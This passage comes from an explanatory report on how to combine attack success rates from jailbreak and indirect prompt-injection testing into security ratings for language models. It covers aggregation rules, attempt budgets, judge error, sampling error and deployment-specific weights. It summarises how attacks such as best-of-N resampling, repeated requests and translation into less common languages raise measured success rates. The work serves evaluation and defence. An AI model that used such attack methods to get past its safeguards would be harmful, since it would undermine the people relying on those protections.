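which is 49.5% for model A and 45.6% for model B. The equally weighted geometric mean of resistance rates is a root of that product, so it puts models in the same order. Unequal weights correspond to unequal numbers of tries. With three tries of type 1 and two of type 2, model A holds out 25.2% of the time and model B 23.7%, so model A looks safer.

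An attacker who knows which attack type each model is weakest against will use that type, succeeding 49% of the time against model A and 32% against model B. The worst-case rule scores each model by this rate. It needs no weights, but it ignores all other rates, so a model with an ASR of 49% on both types would score the same as model A. One noisy estimate can also decide a model's rank. With many attack types, the highest measured rate tends to be an overestimate, because chance errors help determine which rate comes out highest.

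The harmonic mean of resistance rates fits an attacker who picks an attack type at random, sticks with it, and loses access at the first blocked attempt. If attempts are independent, the expected number of successes before the first block is $p_i/q_i$, which averages 0.49 across attack types for model A and 0.36 for model B.

The geometric mean of ASRs fits an attacker who needs every attack type to work, as in a two-stage attack on an agent. If the stages are independent, the attack works 0.49% of the time against model A and 6.4% against model B, so model A is much safer against this attacker. But the attack types in a rating are usually alternatives, so a builder who wants a geometric mean should normally take it of the resistance rates.

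The two-stage case also shows a limit of sums, because a weakness on type 1 does more damage the weaker the model is on type 2. According to the OECD handbook, a sum is valid only if the trade-off between two components doesn't depend on the levels of the others. As a counterexample, it cites laboratory experiments in which several air pollutants together harmed plants much more than the sum of their separate effects.

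### When outcomes aren't independent

An ASR is an average over many attacker goals, and a model may resist attacks on some goals much better than on others. Suppose type 2 works against model B on every goal where type 1 works. An attacker who tries both then succeeds on 32% of goals, the same as with type 2 alone. If the two types never work on the same goal, the attacker succeeds on 52%. For model A, the range is only 49% to 50% because type 1 adds little.

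If the attacks' successes overlap completely, the chance that at least one succeeds equals the highest ASR, as in the worst-case rule. If they don't overlap at all, it equals the sum of the ASRs, which ranks the models in the same order as an equally weighted average. If they are independent, the chance falls between these limits and ranks the models as the geometric mean does. So even for an attacker who tries every attack once, the right rule depends on how much the successes overlap.

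Some goals are probably easier to achieve than others, whatever the method. That would produce overlap and widen model B's lead. To measure the overlap, a tester has to run both types of attack on the same goals and record the joint results, because it can't be calculated from separate ASRs.

Repeated tries of one attack type raise the same problem. An ASR of 20% could mean that every try has a 20% chance of success, whatever the goal, or that attacks always succeed on a fifth of the goals and never on the rest. With ten tries per goal, the attacker would achieve 89% of the goals in the first case and 20% in the second. Tries are also not independent when the attacker learns from a blocked attempt, or when the operator responds to one by suspending the attacker's account.

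### The Human Development Index

In 2010, UNDP replaced the arithmetic mean in its Human Development Index with a geometric mean. The three components are life expectancy, education and the logarithm of income, each scaled from 0 at a fixed minimum to 1 at a fixed maximum. UNDP wanted to end perfect substitution between components, which critics of the old formula had attacked. A 1% decline in any component's index now has the same effect on the total, according to UNDP's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Countries with uneven development lost the most points, but the change had only a moderate effect on ranks.

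The economist Martin Ravallion objected to the trade-offs that the new formula implied. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he calculated how much extra annual income per person would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy in the index. The amount was $0.51 in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised annual income in Zimbabwe by $0.52 per person and cut life expectancy by a year would therefore raise the country's score.

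This happens because Zimbabwe's income was close to the scale's minimum of $163, so its income index was close to zero. Under a geometric mean, a tiny gain in a component near zero makes up for a large loss elsewhere. Ravallion found that switching to the geometric mean lowered the implied value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries.

Rodríguez, in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, defended the change for UNDP against an earlier version of this objection. He argued that a country should give health more priority after a health crisis such as an HIV epidemic, and that an arithmetic mean can't reflect this. Any rule that can reflect it will show large differences in trade-offs between countries. He also argued that the index measures people's capabilities, not how much they value a longer life, and that extra income expands capabilities far more in poor countries than in rich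 ones. The new formula lowered sub-Saharan Africa's average from 64.1% to 62.3% of the world average, which Rodríguez considered a small difference.

Ravallion (2010) pointed out in a rejoinder, *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, that an index can limit substitution without producing these particular trade-offs, and recommended one designed by the economist Satya Chakravarty. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs, but that the Human Development Index gives more sensible rankings.

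A geometric mean of resistance rates can produce trade-offs that look as strange as the 51 cents. If a model resists 90% of type 1 attacks and 2% of type 2 attacks, raising the 2% to 4% makes up for a fall from 90% to 45% on type 1. An attacker who tries each type once, with independent outcomes, succeeds 98.2% of the time either way, so the trade is fair against this attacker. But a company that faces mostly type 1 attacks would be much worse off. Ravallion's test is therefore worth applying to a security rating, but whether a trade-off is reasonable depends on the attacker.

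An index can also mix rules. UNDP's 2010 formula used a geometric mean both across the three components and for the two measures within education. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) keep the geometric mean across components but use an arithmetic mean within education, so children's expected schooling can fully offset low schooling among adults. A security rating could likewise allow full compensation among closely related attack types and less between unrelated ones.

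### Pass/fail limits

A builder can also set a limit $t$ on the ASR and add up the weights of the types on which a model stays within it:

$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathbf{1}[p_i \le t].$$

With equal weights, model A looks safer for any limit from 1% up to 20%, because it passes on type 1 and model B passes on neither type. From 20% to 32%, each model passes on one type and they tie. From 32% to 49%, model B passes on both types and looks safer. At 49% and above, they tie again.

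A limit makes sense if attackers compare costs and gains. If an attempt costs an attacker $1 and a success brings in $4, only attack types with an ASR above 25% are worth trying. A limit can also come from a company's own rules on acceptable risk. If a model has to pass on every attack type, a strong result on one can't offset a failure on another.

The drawback of a pass/fail rule is that it ignores all differences between ASRs on the same side of the limit, while a tiny difference between ASRs on opposite sides can change the ranking. With a limit of 25%, an ASR of 24% counts the same as 1% but differently from 26%.

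### Using ranks instead of rates

Rank-based rules use only the order of the models on each attack type. A Borda count gives a model one point for each model it beats on each type, then adds up the points. As Gordienko and colleagues note, this gives the same ranking as the mean win rate, which many AI benchmarks report. In a pairwise comparison, the approach of the 18th-century mathematician Condorcet, one model wins against another if it does better on types that carry more than half the total weight.

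Models A and B tie under both rules because each wins on one attack type. If the weights are unequal, whichever model wins on the heavier type wins overall. For this reason, the OECD handbook advises against giving any component more than half the weight in a pairwise comparison. With only two types, following that advice means weighting them equally, so any two models that each win on one type tie. Pairwise comparison is therefore of little use for ratings with fewer than three types.

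Ranks have the advantage of not depending on the scale. If a builder switches from counting single tries to counting whether any of ten independent tries succeeds, the gaps between models change but their order stays the same. In a pairwise comparison, the weights can also express importance, as most people intend, because they no longer set how many points on one type of attack offset a point on another. A Borda count is still compensatory, however, because places gained on one type of attack make up for places lost on another.

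Pairwise comparison ignores the size of the gaps between models. Suppose one model has attack success rates of 9%, 9% and 80% on three attack types, and another has 10%, 10% and 20%. The first model wins the comparison by two types to one, although few buyers would want it.

Under a Borda count, adding a model can change the order of two others, as Llama-2 did in the world history ranking. Adding a model with ASRs of 10% and 60% puts model A ahead of model B, because the new model beats B on type 1 and beats A on neither type. Adding one with 30% and 40% instead puts model B ahead. In an OECD handbook example with seven indicators, four countries score 13, 12, 11 and 6, and removing the last-place country reverses the order of the other three.

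When two models are compared directly, other models don't affect the result, but the results of several such comparisons may not form a ranking. Gordienko and colleagues compared the accuracy, speed and output length of three language models on a set of logic questions. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. They found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects they searched.

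The handbook's remedy is to choose the complete ranking that agrees with the most pairwise results. Ten models can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, so finding that ranking can take a lot of computation. Adding a model can still change the order of the others, though according to the handbook this happens less often than with a Borda count.

The choice of rule can change a ranking substantially on real data. In the handbook's ranking of 23 countries on the Technology Achievement Index, with equal weights, South Korea comes fifth by arithmetic mean, ninth by pairwise comparison and sixteenth by geometric mean. Its patent figure was more than four times Finland's, but its internet figure was 4.8 to Finland's 200.2. Its patents make up for much less of that weakness under the geometric mean than under the arithmetic mean.

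### What Arrow's theorem implies

Cycles and reversals are instances of a general result. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining two or more rankings of at least three alternatives can meet all of the following conditions:

- It accepts any combination of rankings.
- It always produces a coherent overall ranking.
- It puts X above Y whenever every individual ranking does.
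- It orders X and Y using only how each ranking orders those two.
- It doesn't let a single ranking always prevail.

Pairwise majority does not produce a coherent ranking when majority preferences form a cycle. The Borda count lets other alternatives affect the order of X and Y.

A rank-based rating may still work despite the theorem, because real results may never include the troublesome combinations. Gordienko and colleagues looked for cases in which the models can be placed on a single line so that each measure's ranking falls steadily on either side of its best model. In those cases, pairwise majority gives a coherent ranking. They found this pattern in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested. Someone building a rating can check for this pattern before choosing a rule.

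The theorem also doesn't rule out a good rating based on ASRs. The OECD handbook concludes from it that no perfect aggregation rule can exist, but that goes too far for ratings that use more than ranks. As *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) notes, the condition about ordering X and Y excludes information about the size of the differences. A weighted average of raw ASRs uses that information. It always produces a ranking, places one model above another if it does better against every attack type, and compares two models using only their own rates. No single attack type always decides the ranking if at least two have positive weights. However, the theorem doesn't determine which weights are right.

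A builder who uses the sizes of the differences has to assume that points on one attack type are comparable with points on another. Economists disagree about a similar assumption for people's welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Arrow thought that comparing utility between people has no meaning, while Amartya Sen argued that ranking social outcomes may require comparable measures of welfare. If ASRs on different attack types aren't comparable, the builder can use only the ranks, and Arrow's theorem applies in full.

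## Measurement studies: whether attack success rates can be compared and added

Even a ranking on one attack type is worth little if the models' ASRs on that type measure different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine when two ASRs can meaningfully be compared. They focus on jailbreaks and conclude that many published comparisons don't meet the conditions.

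The argument starts with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive, against 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial. The claim that the new treatment is better also covers other patients, and it would be unsupported if the researchers had counted survival after two years in one group and three in the other. A significance test would not reveal that mistake, because both percentages could be precise.

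An ASR is likewise an estimate of the probability that an attack from some larger population of attacks succeeds. To define that probability, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which goals attackers pursue, what resources and access they have, and how single attempts combine into success on a goal. The last is needed because many published ASRs are the share of goals achieved, not the share of attempts that succeeded. For two ASRs to support a conclusion about safety, the probabilities they estimate must be worth comparing ("conceptual coherence"), and each ASR must measure its own probability accurately ("measurement validity").

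To compare models' attack success rates, a leaderboard needs to use the same goals, attempt budget, judge and access for every model. Researchers working on automated attacks used at least nine different test setups before *HarmBench* (2024), a suite of harmful requests meant to standardize testing.

Equal access is hard to arrange because some attacks use a model's internal gradients, which outsiders can compute only if the developer has released the weights. To use such an attack on a closed model, a tester has to reuse attack text developed on another model. A higher ASR for the open model may then reflect the stronger attack. A buyer may still want to know about the higher rate, since real attackers have the same advantage, but the comparison then reflects how the models were released as well as the models themselves.

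Testing every model on the same goals doesn't make attack success rates comparable if those goals aren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reread 160 requests that Junjie Chu and colleagues had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of them had succeeded without any jailbreak. Some were ordinary questions, such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten about political activities, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that reasonably helps with requests like these can get a worse security score for it.

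### Attempt budgets

The attempt budget, the number of tries an attacker gets at each goal, can reverse a ranking before anyone chooses a weight. Suppose model X always fails on 10% of prompts and never on the rest, while model Y fails 5% of the time on every prompt. With one attempt per prompt, their ASRs are 10% and 5%, so Y looks safer. If the attacker gets ten independent attempts per prompt and needs only one to succeed, X stays at 10% and Y rises to $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The order changes at the third attempt, when Y reaches about 14%.

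If $p$ is the chance that one attempt works on a given goal, the ASR with a budget of $K$ independent attempts is

$$\text{ASR}_K = \operatorname{E}\big[1 - (1-p)^K\big],$$

where the average runs over goals. Among models with the same single-attempt ASR, the one whose failures are spread most evenly across goals therefore does worst under a larger budget.

Either order of X and Y can be right, depending on the threat. A company worried about casual misuse might care about success on the first attempt, while one worried about automated attacks should care about success within a hundred. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) argues for large attempt budgets because attackers can automate their attempts and run them in parallel. It also reports a reversal between two attack methods, though not between models. On GPT-4.1-mini, the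 method that did better with one attempt did worse with many.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison in which one attack got 392 times as many attempts per goal as the other. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues had reported an ASR of 89% for their own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an established attack. Their attack drew eight responses under each of 49 generation settings, 392 in all, and they counted a goal as achieved if the best response succeeded. The established attack got one response per goal. If a single response has even a 1% chance of success, 392 independent responses have a 98% chance of including at least one success.

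To see how much of the advantage came from the budget, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses per prompt under each setting. The single-response ASR stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is), but the best-of-49 ASR rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which barely changes the average but makes at least one success in 49 tries much more likely.

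They also sent Chu and colleagues' 160 unmodified requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high temperature, and got an ASR of 83%. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreak methods on that model, also with about 50 tries. The best reached 88%, and most were below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but repeating the requests is clearly a strong attack.

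Nguyen and colleagues found the same thing with 50 other requests. When Llama 2 answered each unmodified request once, neither their keyword judge nor their language-model judge recorded any successes. When it answered each request 100 times, the attack success rate was 100% according to the keyword judge and 50% according to the language-model judge. Some responses were incoherent or off topic, which helps explain the gap between the judges.

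*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used fixed sets of jailbreaks prepared on other models, which represent a different attacker from one who adapts over a conversation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats single-attempt, multi-attempt and multi-turn attack success rates (ASRs) as estimates of different quantities, and warns against combining them into one robustness curve unless the attacks, judges and sampling rules match. It recommends choosing a series of attack budgets before testing and reporting the ASR at each one. A rating can still average single-turn and multi-turn ASRs if its weights represent a mix of attackers, each with its own budget.

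### Judge error

Suppose the true success rate is $\alpha$. A judge recognizes some share of the real successes, the true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly counts some share of the failures as successes, the false positive rate (FPR). The expected ASR is then

$$\operatorname{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the judge recognizes 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes. On the second, the figures are 90% and 30%. The expected ASRs are therefore 46% and 60%, so the first system looks 14 points safer even though the two are equally vulnerable. Checking the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because it is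 the same on both systems.

Something similar happened when Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues ran a jailbreak on two real Anthropic models and scored the results with two judges. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. Which model looks safer therefore depends on the judge, and no choice of weights can correct for that.

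Judges' error rates can also differ between attack types, which amounts to a hidden change of weights. Rearranging the formula gives $\text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\alpha$, so one true point on type $i$ moves the aggregate score by only $w_i(\text{TPR}_i - \text{FPR}_i)$ points. Suppose a language model grades type 1 attacks with a $\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$ of 0.45, and a program checks type 2 attacks with a difference of 0.9. Equal nominal weights then act like weights of 33/67. If the ASRs of models A and B in the running example are their true rates, model A's 19-point advantage on type 1 shrinks to 8.6 measured points, and its 17-point disadvantage on type 2 shrinks to 15.3. Model B then leads by 3.4 points on the equally weighted measured average, even though model A has the better true average.

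A builder who knows a judge's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) can recover the true attack success rate from the measured one (ASR) as $(\text{ASR} - \text{FPR})/(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$. For this reason, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each model and attack method, since a single correction factor won't work for all of them. In Nguyen and colleagues' results, a fine-tuned classifier counted no successes in 150 cases of one attack, while their language-model judge counted 56. For another attack, the classifier counted 94 and the language model counted 4, so neither judge was consistently stricter. The second attack translated requests into less common languages, and in 31 of the 50 final responses they reviewed from one model, the model had only translated the request back into English.

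*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used judges with human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models under five attacks. In a sample balanced so that guessing would be right half the time, the judges did little better than guessing. On responses to plain harmful requests, for example, HarmBench's judge was right 45% of the time for a Llama model and 58% of the time for a Gemma model. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed and were wrong.

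"Coin flip" probably overstates the typical error, however, because the human labelers saw only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. That sample leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right, and it can't be used to estimate how many real successes the other judge missed. Still, errors among flagged responses matter most, because those are the responses an ASR counts as successes.

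False positives inflate ASR much more when an attack gets many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, a model that never responds harmfully will have an ASR of about 63% after 100 attempts. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks in the human-label study, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison it ranked first by ASR, but last after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged responses that humans also considered harmful. They suggest collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

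### Saturated components

A component is saturated when nearly every model passes it or nearly every model fails it. In a weighted average, its term $w_i p_i$ is about the same for every model, so its effective weight is close to zero. Suppose three attack types have weights of 50%, 25% and 25%, and every model has an ASR of 100% on the first. The ranking then depends only on the other two types, weighted equally, although the first has half the nominal weight. A geometric mean of resistance rates would instead give every model a score of zero.

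Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, describes the same effect for single test questions. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. The information that item $j$ gives about a model of ability $\theta$ is

$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\, P_j(\theta)\,\big(1 - P_j(\theta)\big),$$

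where $P_j(\theta)$ is the model's chance of passing and $a_j$ measures how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. An item that a model passes half the time is about 25 times as informative as one it passes 99% of the time, if $a_j$ is the same.

Saturation often comes from testing with too few attacks. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) first tested jailbreak resistance with a single well-known template, and 11 of 22 models refused every request. When they averaged the results over three templates, no model had a perfect score.

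A large attempt budget can also saturate a component near 100%. If single attempts succeed 5% of the time against one model and 50% against another, regardless of the goal, the ASRs after 100 attempts are 99.4% and 100%. Yet an attacker needs 20 attempts on average against the first model and two against the second. Ratings that count attempts or money still show this difference. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the cost of breaking a model varies more than a hundredfold.

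A saturated component may still belong in a rating. If every model fails against some attack, a buyer needs to know that, even though it doesn't help in choosing between the models.

### Sampling error

Even with the same goals, budget and judge, two ASRs can differ by chance. An ASR of $p$ from $n$ independent attempts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and a 95% margin of error is about twice that. 0DIN's *llm rankings*, a live leaderboard that tests models with exploits validated by researchers, publishes the counts needed to calculate this margin. At one update, 492 of 1,385 attacks had succeeded against GPT-5.4 and 465 of 1,385 against Grok 4.20. The difference of 1.9 percentage points is within its margin of error of 3.5 points, so it could be due to chance. So could the 1.0-point difference between Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, in third and fourth place, which has a margin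 of 2.6 points. The 15-point gap between second and third place is far too big to be due to chance.

Testing two models on the same attacks can shrink the margin of error, because attacks that succeed or fail against both provide no evidence about which is safer. If GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 faced the same 1,385 attacks and had different outcomes on fewer than about 190 of them, the gap of 27 successes would be larger than chance usually produces. Gemini 3.5 Flash faced 1,683 attacks and GPT-5 mini faced 1,598, so they can't have faced exactly the same set. A larger sample doesn't correct for one model facing harder attacks than another.

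Sampling error carries over into the aggregate. If the ASRs of models A and B came from 200 attempts per attack type, model A's one-point lead under equal weights would have a margin of error of 5.5 points. Getting that margin below one point would take about 6,100 attempts per type for each model. With 200 attempts per type, the estimated crossover weight of 0.47 also has a 95% interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.63, so a builder couldn't tell whether a weight of 0.50 is above or below the true crossover.

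All these margins assume independent attempts, but attempts within one conversation usually aren't. Once a model has started to cooperate, the next attempt is probably more likely to work. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of attempts per conversation and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes in the same conversation. Take 1,000 attempts in 200 conversations of five, with a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the data are worth about 333 independent attempts, and the margin on an ASR of 20% grows from 2.5 points to 4.3. If every conversation succeeds or fails as a whole, only 200 independent results remain and the margin is 5.5 points. Cisco's multi-turn data have this structure, with several attacks per conversation.

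The same thing happens when a tester applies many templates to a few goals, or samples one prompt repeatedly. When estimating the error, it is safest to resample whole conversations or goals, because resampling single attempts makes the ranking look more certain than it is.

### Safety scores and general capability

A set of ASRs could meet all these conditions and still mostly measure the models' general capability. To test safety benchmarks for this problem, Ren and colleagues (2024) condensed the results of 12 capability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models, then correlated those scores with the models' safety benchmark results. Many of the correlations were high, including 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore raise its safety score on those benchmarks just by training a bigger model.

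Scores on older security benchmarks, which try to confuse models with misleading or altered text, had correlations of 46% to 82% with capability. Resistance to three sets of jailbreaks had correlations of −28% to −43% with capability, so more capable models tended to be somewhat easier to jailbreak. An aggregate that mixed the two kinds of test would partly reward capability and partly penalize it, in proportions set by the weights.

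Later results suggest that the relationship depends on which models are tested. Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.08) between knowledge-test scores and jailbreak resistance in 21 models from 2024 and 2025. In a larger group of 41, the correlation was +0.34, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Among models with similar knowledge scores, jailbreak resistance differed by developer, which is some evidence that developers' choices matter, not just scale.

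A model's capability can still affect its safety score. AgentHarm, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. The small Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models, 0.89, but was second to last in resisting injected instructions. GPT-4.1-nano was best at resisting injections but scored only 0.42 on AgentHarm.

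Small samples can also suggest trade-offs that aren't there. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm safety and the ability to recognize harmless agent behavior when they tested seven models, but +0.02 with 18 models. Setting weights to balance the apparent trade-off in the smaller sample would have meant correcting for noise.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that no single safety ability explained results on their eight benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variation among models, while three, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. On two of the benchmarks, models that better resisted harmful requests tended to be less willing to answer harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations of about −0.7. So a model can lower its ASR by refusing more requests of every kind, and a rating built only from ASRs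 includes no penalty for refusing the harmless ones.

### From failure rates to harm

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. The review also found that 81% tested only for known risks and 68% used isolated single-turn exchanges. An equally weighted average over such benchmarks therefore favors models that resist single-turn attacks well.

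Their main objection is that a failure rate captures only part of risk, which in safety engineering also depends on how often a hazard arises and how bad the consequences are. They propose multiplying each failure rate by how common that kind of request is in real use. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests and 4.9% of hateful or toxic ones, about a twofold difference. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, the two kinds made up 0.05% and 0.14% of requests, respectively. Multiplying gives about 1.1 and 6.9 failures per 100,000 requests, which is roughly a sixfold difference.

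Weighting failure rates by how often each attack occurs works better for ordinary misuse than for deliberate attacks. Attackers are likely to try more of whatever works, so an attack's frequency depends partly on the failure rate it is supposed to weight. An attack that is rare in today's conversation logs may be rare only because few people have discovered it.

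## Expert judgment: where defensible weights could come from

Besides frequency, a builder can base weights on the severity of the harm, the skill or money an attack takes, or how exposed a particular deployment is. A builder who knows none of these may fall back on equal weights.

Frequency and severity together fit the weighted average exactly. Suppose an operator expects $n_i$ attacks of type $i$ in a month, and each success does harm $h_i$. The expected harm is

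$$\sum_i n_i\, h_i\, p_i,$$

so each weight should be proportional to $n_i h_i$. That product is what one extra point of ASR on type $i$ would cost the operator, which makes it a real exchange rate and not just a statement of importance.

The difficult part is setting $h_i$, because someone has to decide how many usable phishing messages are as bad as one leaked medical record, and test results can't settle that. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, similarly concedes in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that finding acceptable trade-offs between the risks and benefits of AI in general requires public discussion and input from many kinds of stakeholder.

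Builders often judge severity earlier, when they choose what to test. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI tested four leading models on whether an attacker could get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Every other harm therefore has a weight of zero. That is reasonable if the concern is catastrophic misuse, but a company worried about leaked customer records would learn little from the ranking.

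An attack's cost can justify giving it a higher or a lower weight. More people can carry out a cheap attack, which argues for a higher weight, but the few who can afford an expensive one may do the most damage. Costs also fall suddenly when someone publishes a working technique. Maple and colleagues advise testers to consider how transferable, scalable and patchable a weakness is before disclosing it, because nobody can patch every copy of a model whose parameters are public. Raters could use the same three considerations to set weights.

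*CyberDualEval* (2026) rates requests for help with software exploits on four levels, according to how much work the attacker would still have to do after a correct but minimal answer. This rating is separate from the severity of the flaw, so two requests involving equally severe flaws can get different ratings if one answer would be nearly a finished attack and the other a small first step.

Equal weighting for lack of knowledge is the weakest of these grounds. If a builder has no idea what weight type 1 should get, every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Model A then has the better average for 53% of those values and model B for 47%. Equal weights rank model A first without showing how close that split is.

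### The same attacks in three deployments

Exposure depends on what the model can read and do, and on who uses it. Type 1 attacks are jailbreaks, and type 2 attacks are indirect prompt injections. The table compares models A and B for three operators, using invented numbers of monthly attempts. Harm is relative to one successful jailbreak in the same deployment.

| Deployment | Jailbreaks (attempts × harm) | Injections (attempts × harm) | Weights | Model A's average ASR | Model B's average ASR |
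|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital chatbot | 300 × 1 | 30 × 30 | 25/75 | 37.0% | 29.0% |
| Coding agent | 50 × 1 | 95 × 10 | 5/95 | 46.6% | 31.4% |
| Public chat service | 8,000 × 1 | 200 × 10 | 80/20 | 10.6% | 22.4% |

The hospital chatbot has access to patients' files and reads letters from outside. Few of those letters contain an attack, but a successful attack could expose a file. The coding agent's users are the company's own developers, who have little reason to jailbreak it. However, the agent reads outside code and web pages all day and can run commands. The public service has a huge number of anonymous users and handles few documents. The hospital and the software company should choose model B and the public service should choose model A, so no single public ranking can be right for all three.

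The hospital's staff might well doubt that a successful injection is 30 times as harmful as a jailbreak, but they don't need the exact figure to choose a model. Given how many attempts of each kind the hospital faces, model B stays ahead as long as an injection is more than about 11 times as harmful, and it's much easier to argue about whether the figure is above 11 than whether it is 30. If the hospital stopped the chatbot from reading outside documents, it would face no injections, and model A would be the better choice.

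### Asking a panel

Most operators don't have counts of attacks, so they ask people to judge the weights. In budget allocation, each expert on a panel divides 100 points among the components, and the builder averages the allocations. The OECD handbook covers this method along with public opinion surveys and conjoint analysis, in which people choose between complete sets of results and a statistician infers the weights from their choices. Because of these comparisons, conjoint analysis comes closest to asking about exchange rates between components.

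If a builder publishes only the average of the experts' weights, readers can't tell whether the experts' weights favored different models. Suppose five experts give type 1 weights of 70, 60, 50, 30 and 20. The average is 46, just below the crossover weight of 47, so model B ranks first. Yet three of the five experts chose weights that put model A first, and the median weight of 50 also puts model A first.

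Another problem with budget allocation is that experts may give points to whatever seems neglected. An expert who thinks developers have ignored indirect prompt injection might give it 60 points to draw attention to it, even if they don't believe it causes most of the harm.

The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, replaces the single allocation with comparisons between two components at a time. The expert rates how much more important one is than the other on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme), where 3 means "moderately" and 5 means "strongly" more important. Here is how an expert on coding agents might compare three attack types. Each entry is the importance of the row relative to the column.

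| | Single-turn jailbreak | Multi-turn jailbreak | Indirect injection | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn jailbreak | 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 10% |
| Multi-turn jailbreak | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 26% |
| Indirect injection | 5 | 3 | 1 | 64% |

Saaty's method takes the weights from the matrix's main eigenvector. With three components, dividing each row's geometric mean by the sum of those means gives the same weights. The row means are 0.41, 1 and 2.47, which add up to 3.87, so indirect injection gets $2.47/3.87$, or 64%.

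The answers also contain a check. If injection is three times as important as multi-turn jailbreaks, and those are three times as important as single-turn ones, then injection should be nine times as important as single-turn jailbreaks. The expert said five. Saaty measures such inconsistency with

$$\text{CR} = \frac{\lambda_{\max} - n}{(n-1)\,\text{RI}},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, $n$ is the number of components, and RI is the average inconsistency of random answers, about 0.58 for three components. Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is 3.04 and the ratio is 0.03, well below the usual limit of 0.10. Passing this test means that the expert's answers roughly agree with each other. They could still all be wrong.

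I'd be wary of the 1-to-9 scale, too.

The method converts experts' verbal judgments into numbers, and the weights depend on which numbers it uses. If "moderately" counted as 2 and "strongly" as 3, the same answers would give indirect injection a weight of 54% instead of 64%. The experts also compare importance, so someone building a rating who wants exchange rates has to reword the question.

### Taking weights from the results

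Other methods derive weights from the models' own results instead of from panels. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of components that varies most among the rated models. Suppose the ASRs for two kinds of jailbreak correlate at 0.8, and indirect injection correlates at only 0.2 with each. If all three are standardized, weights proportional to the first principal component are 41% for each kind of jailbreak and 18% for indirect injection.

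Indirect injection gets the smallest weight because its scores correlate least with the others, regardless of how dangerous it is. If anything, an attack type that the others don't predict adds the most information. Versions that keep several components reduce this problem, but their weights still describe overlap in the data. Principal components can justify merging two tests that measure nearly the same thing, but not a claim that one attack matters more than another.

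"Benefit of the doubt" weighting gives each model the weights that favor it most. It comes from data envelopment analysis, a method for comparing the efficiency of organizations such as schools and hospitals. If $q_{mi}$ is model $m$'s resistance rate on type $i$, the model's score is

$$B_m = \max_{w \ge 0} \sum_i w_i\, q_{mi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i\, q_{ki} \le 1 \text{ for every model } k.$$

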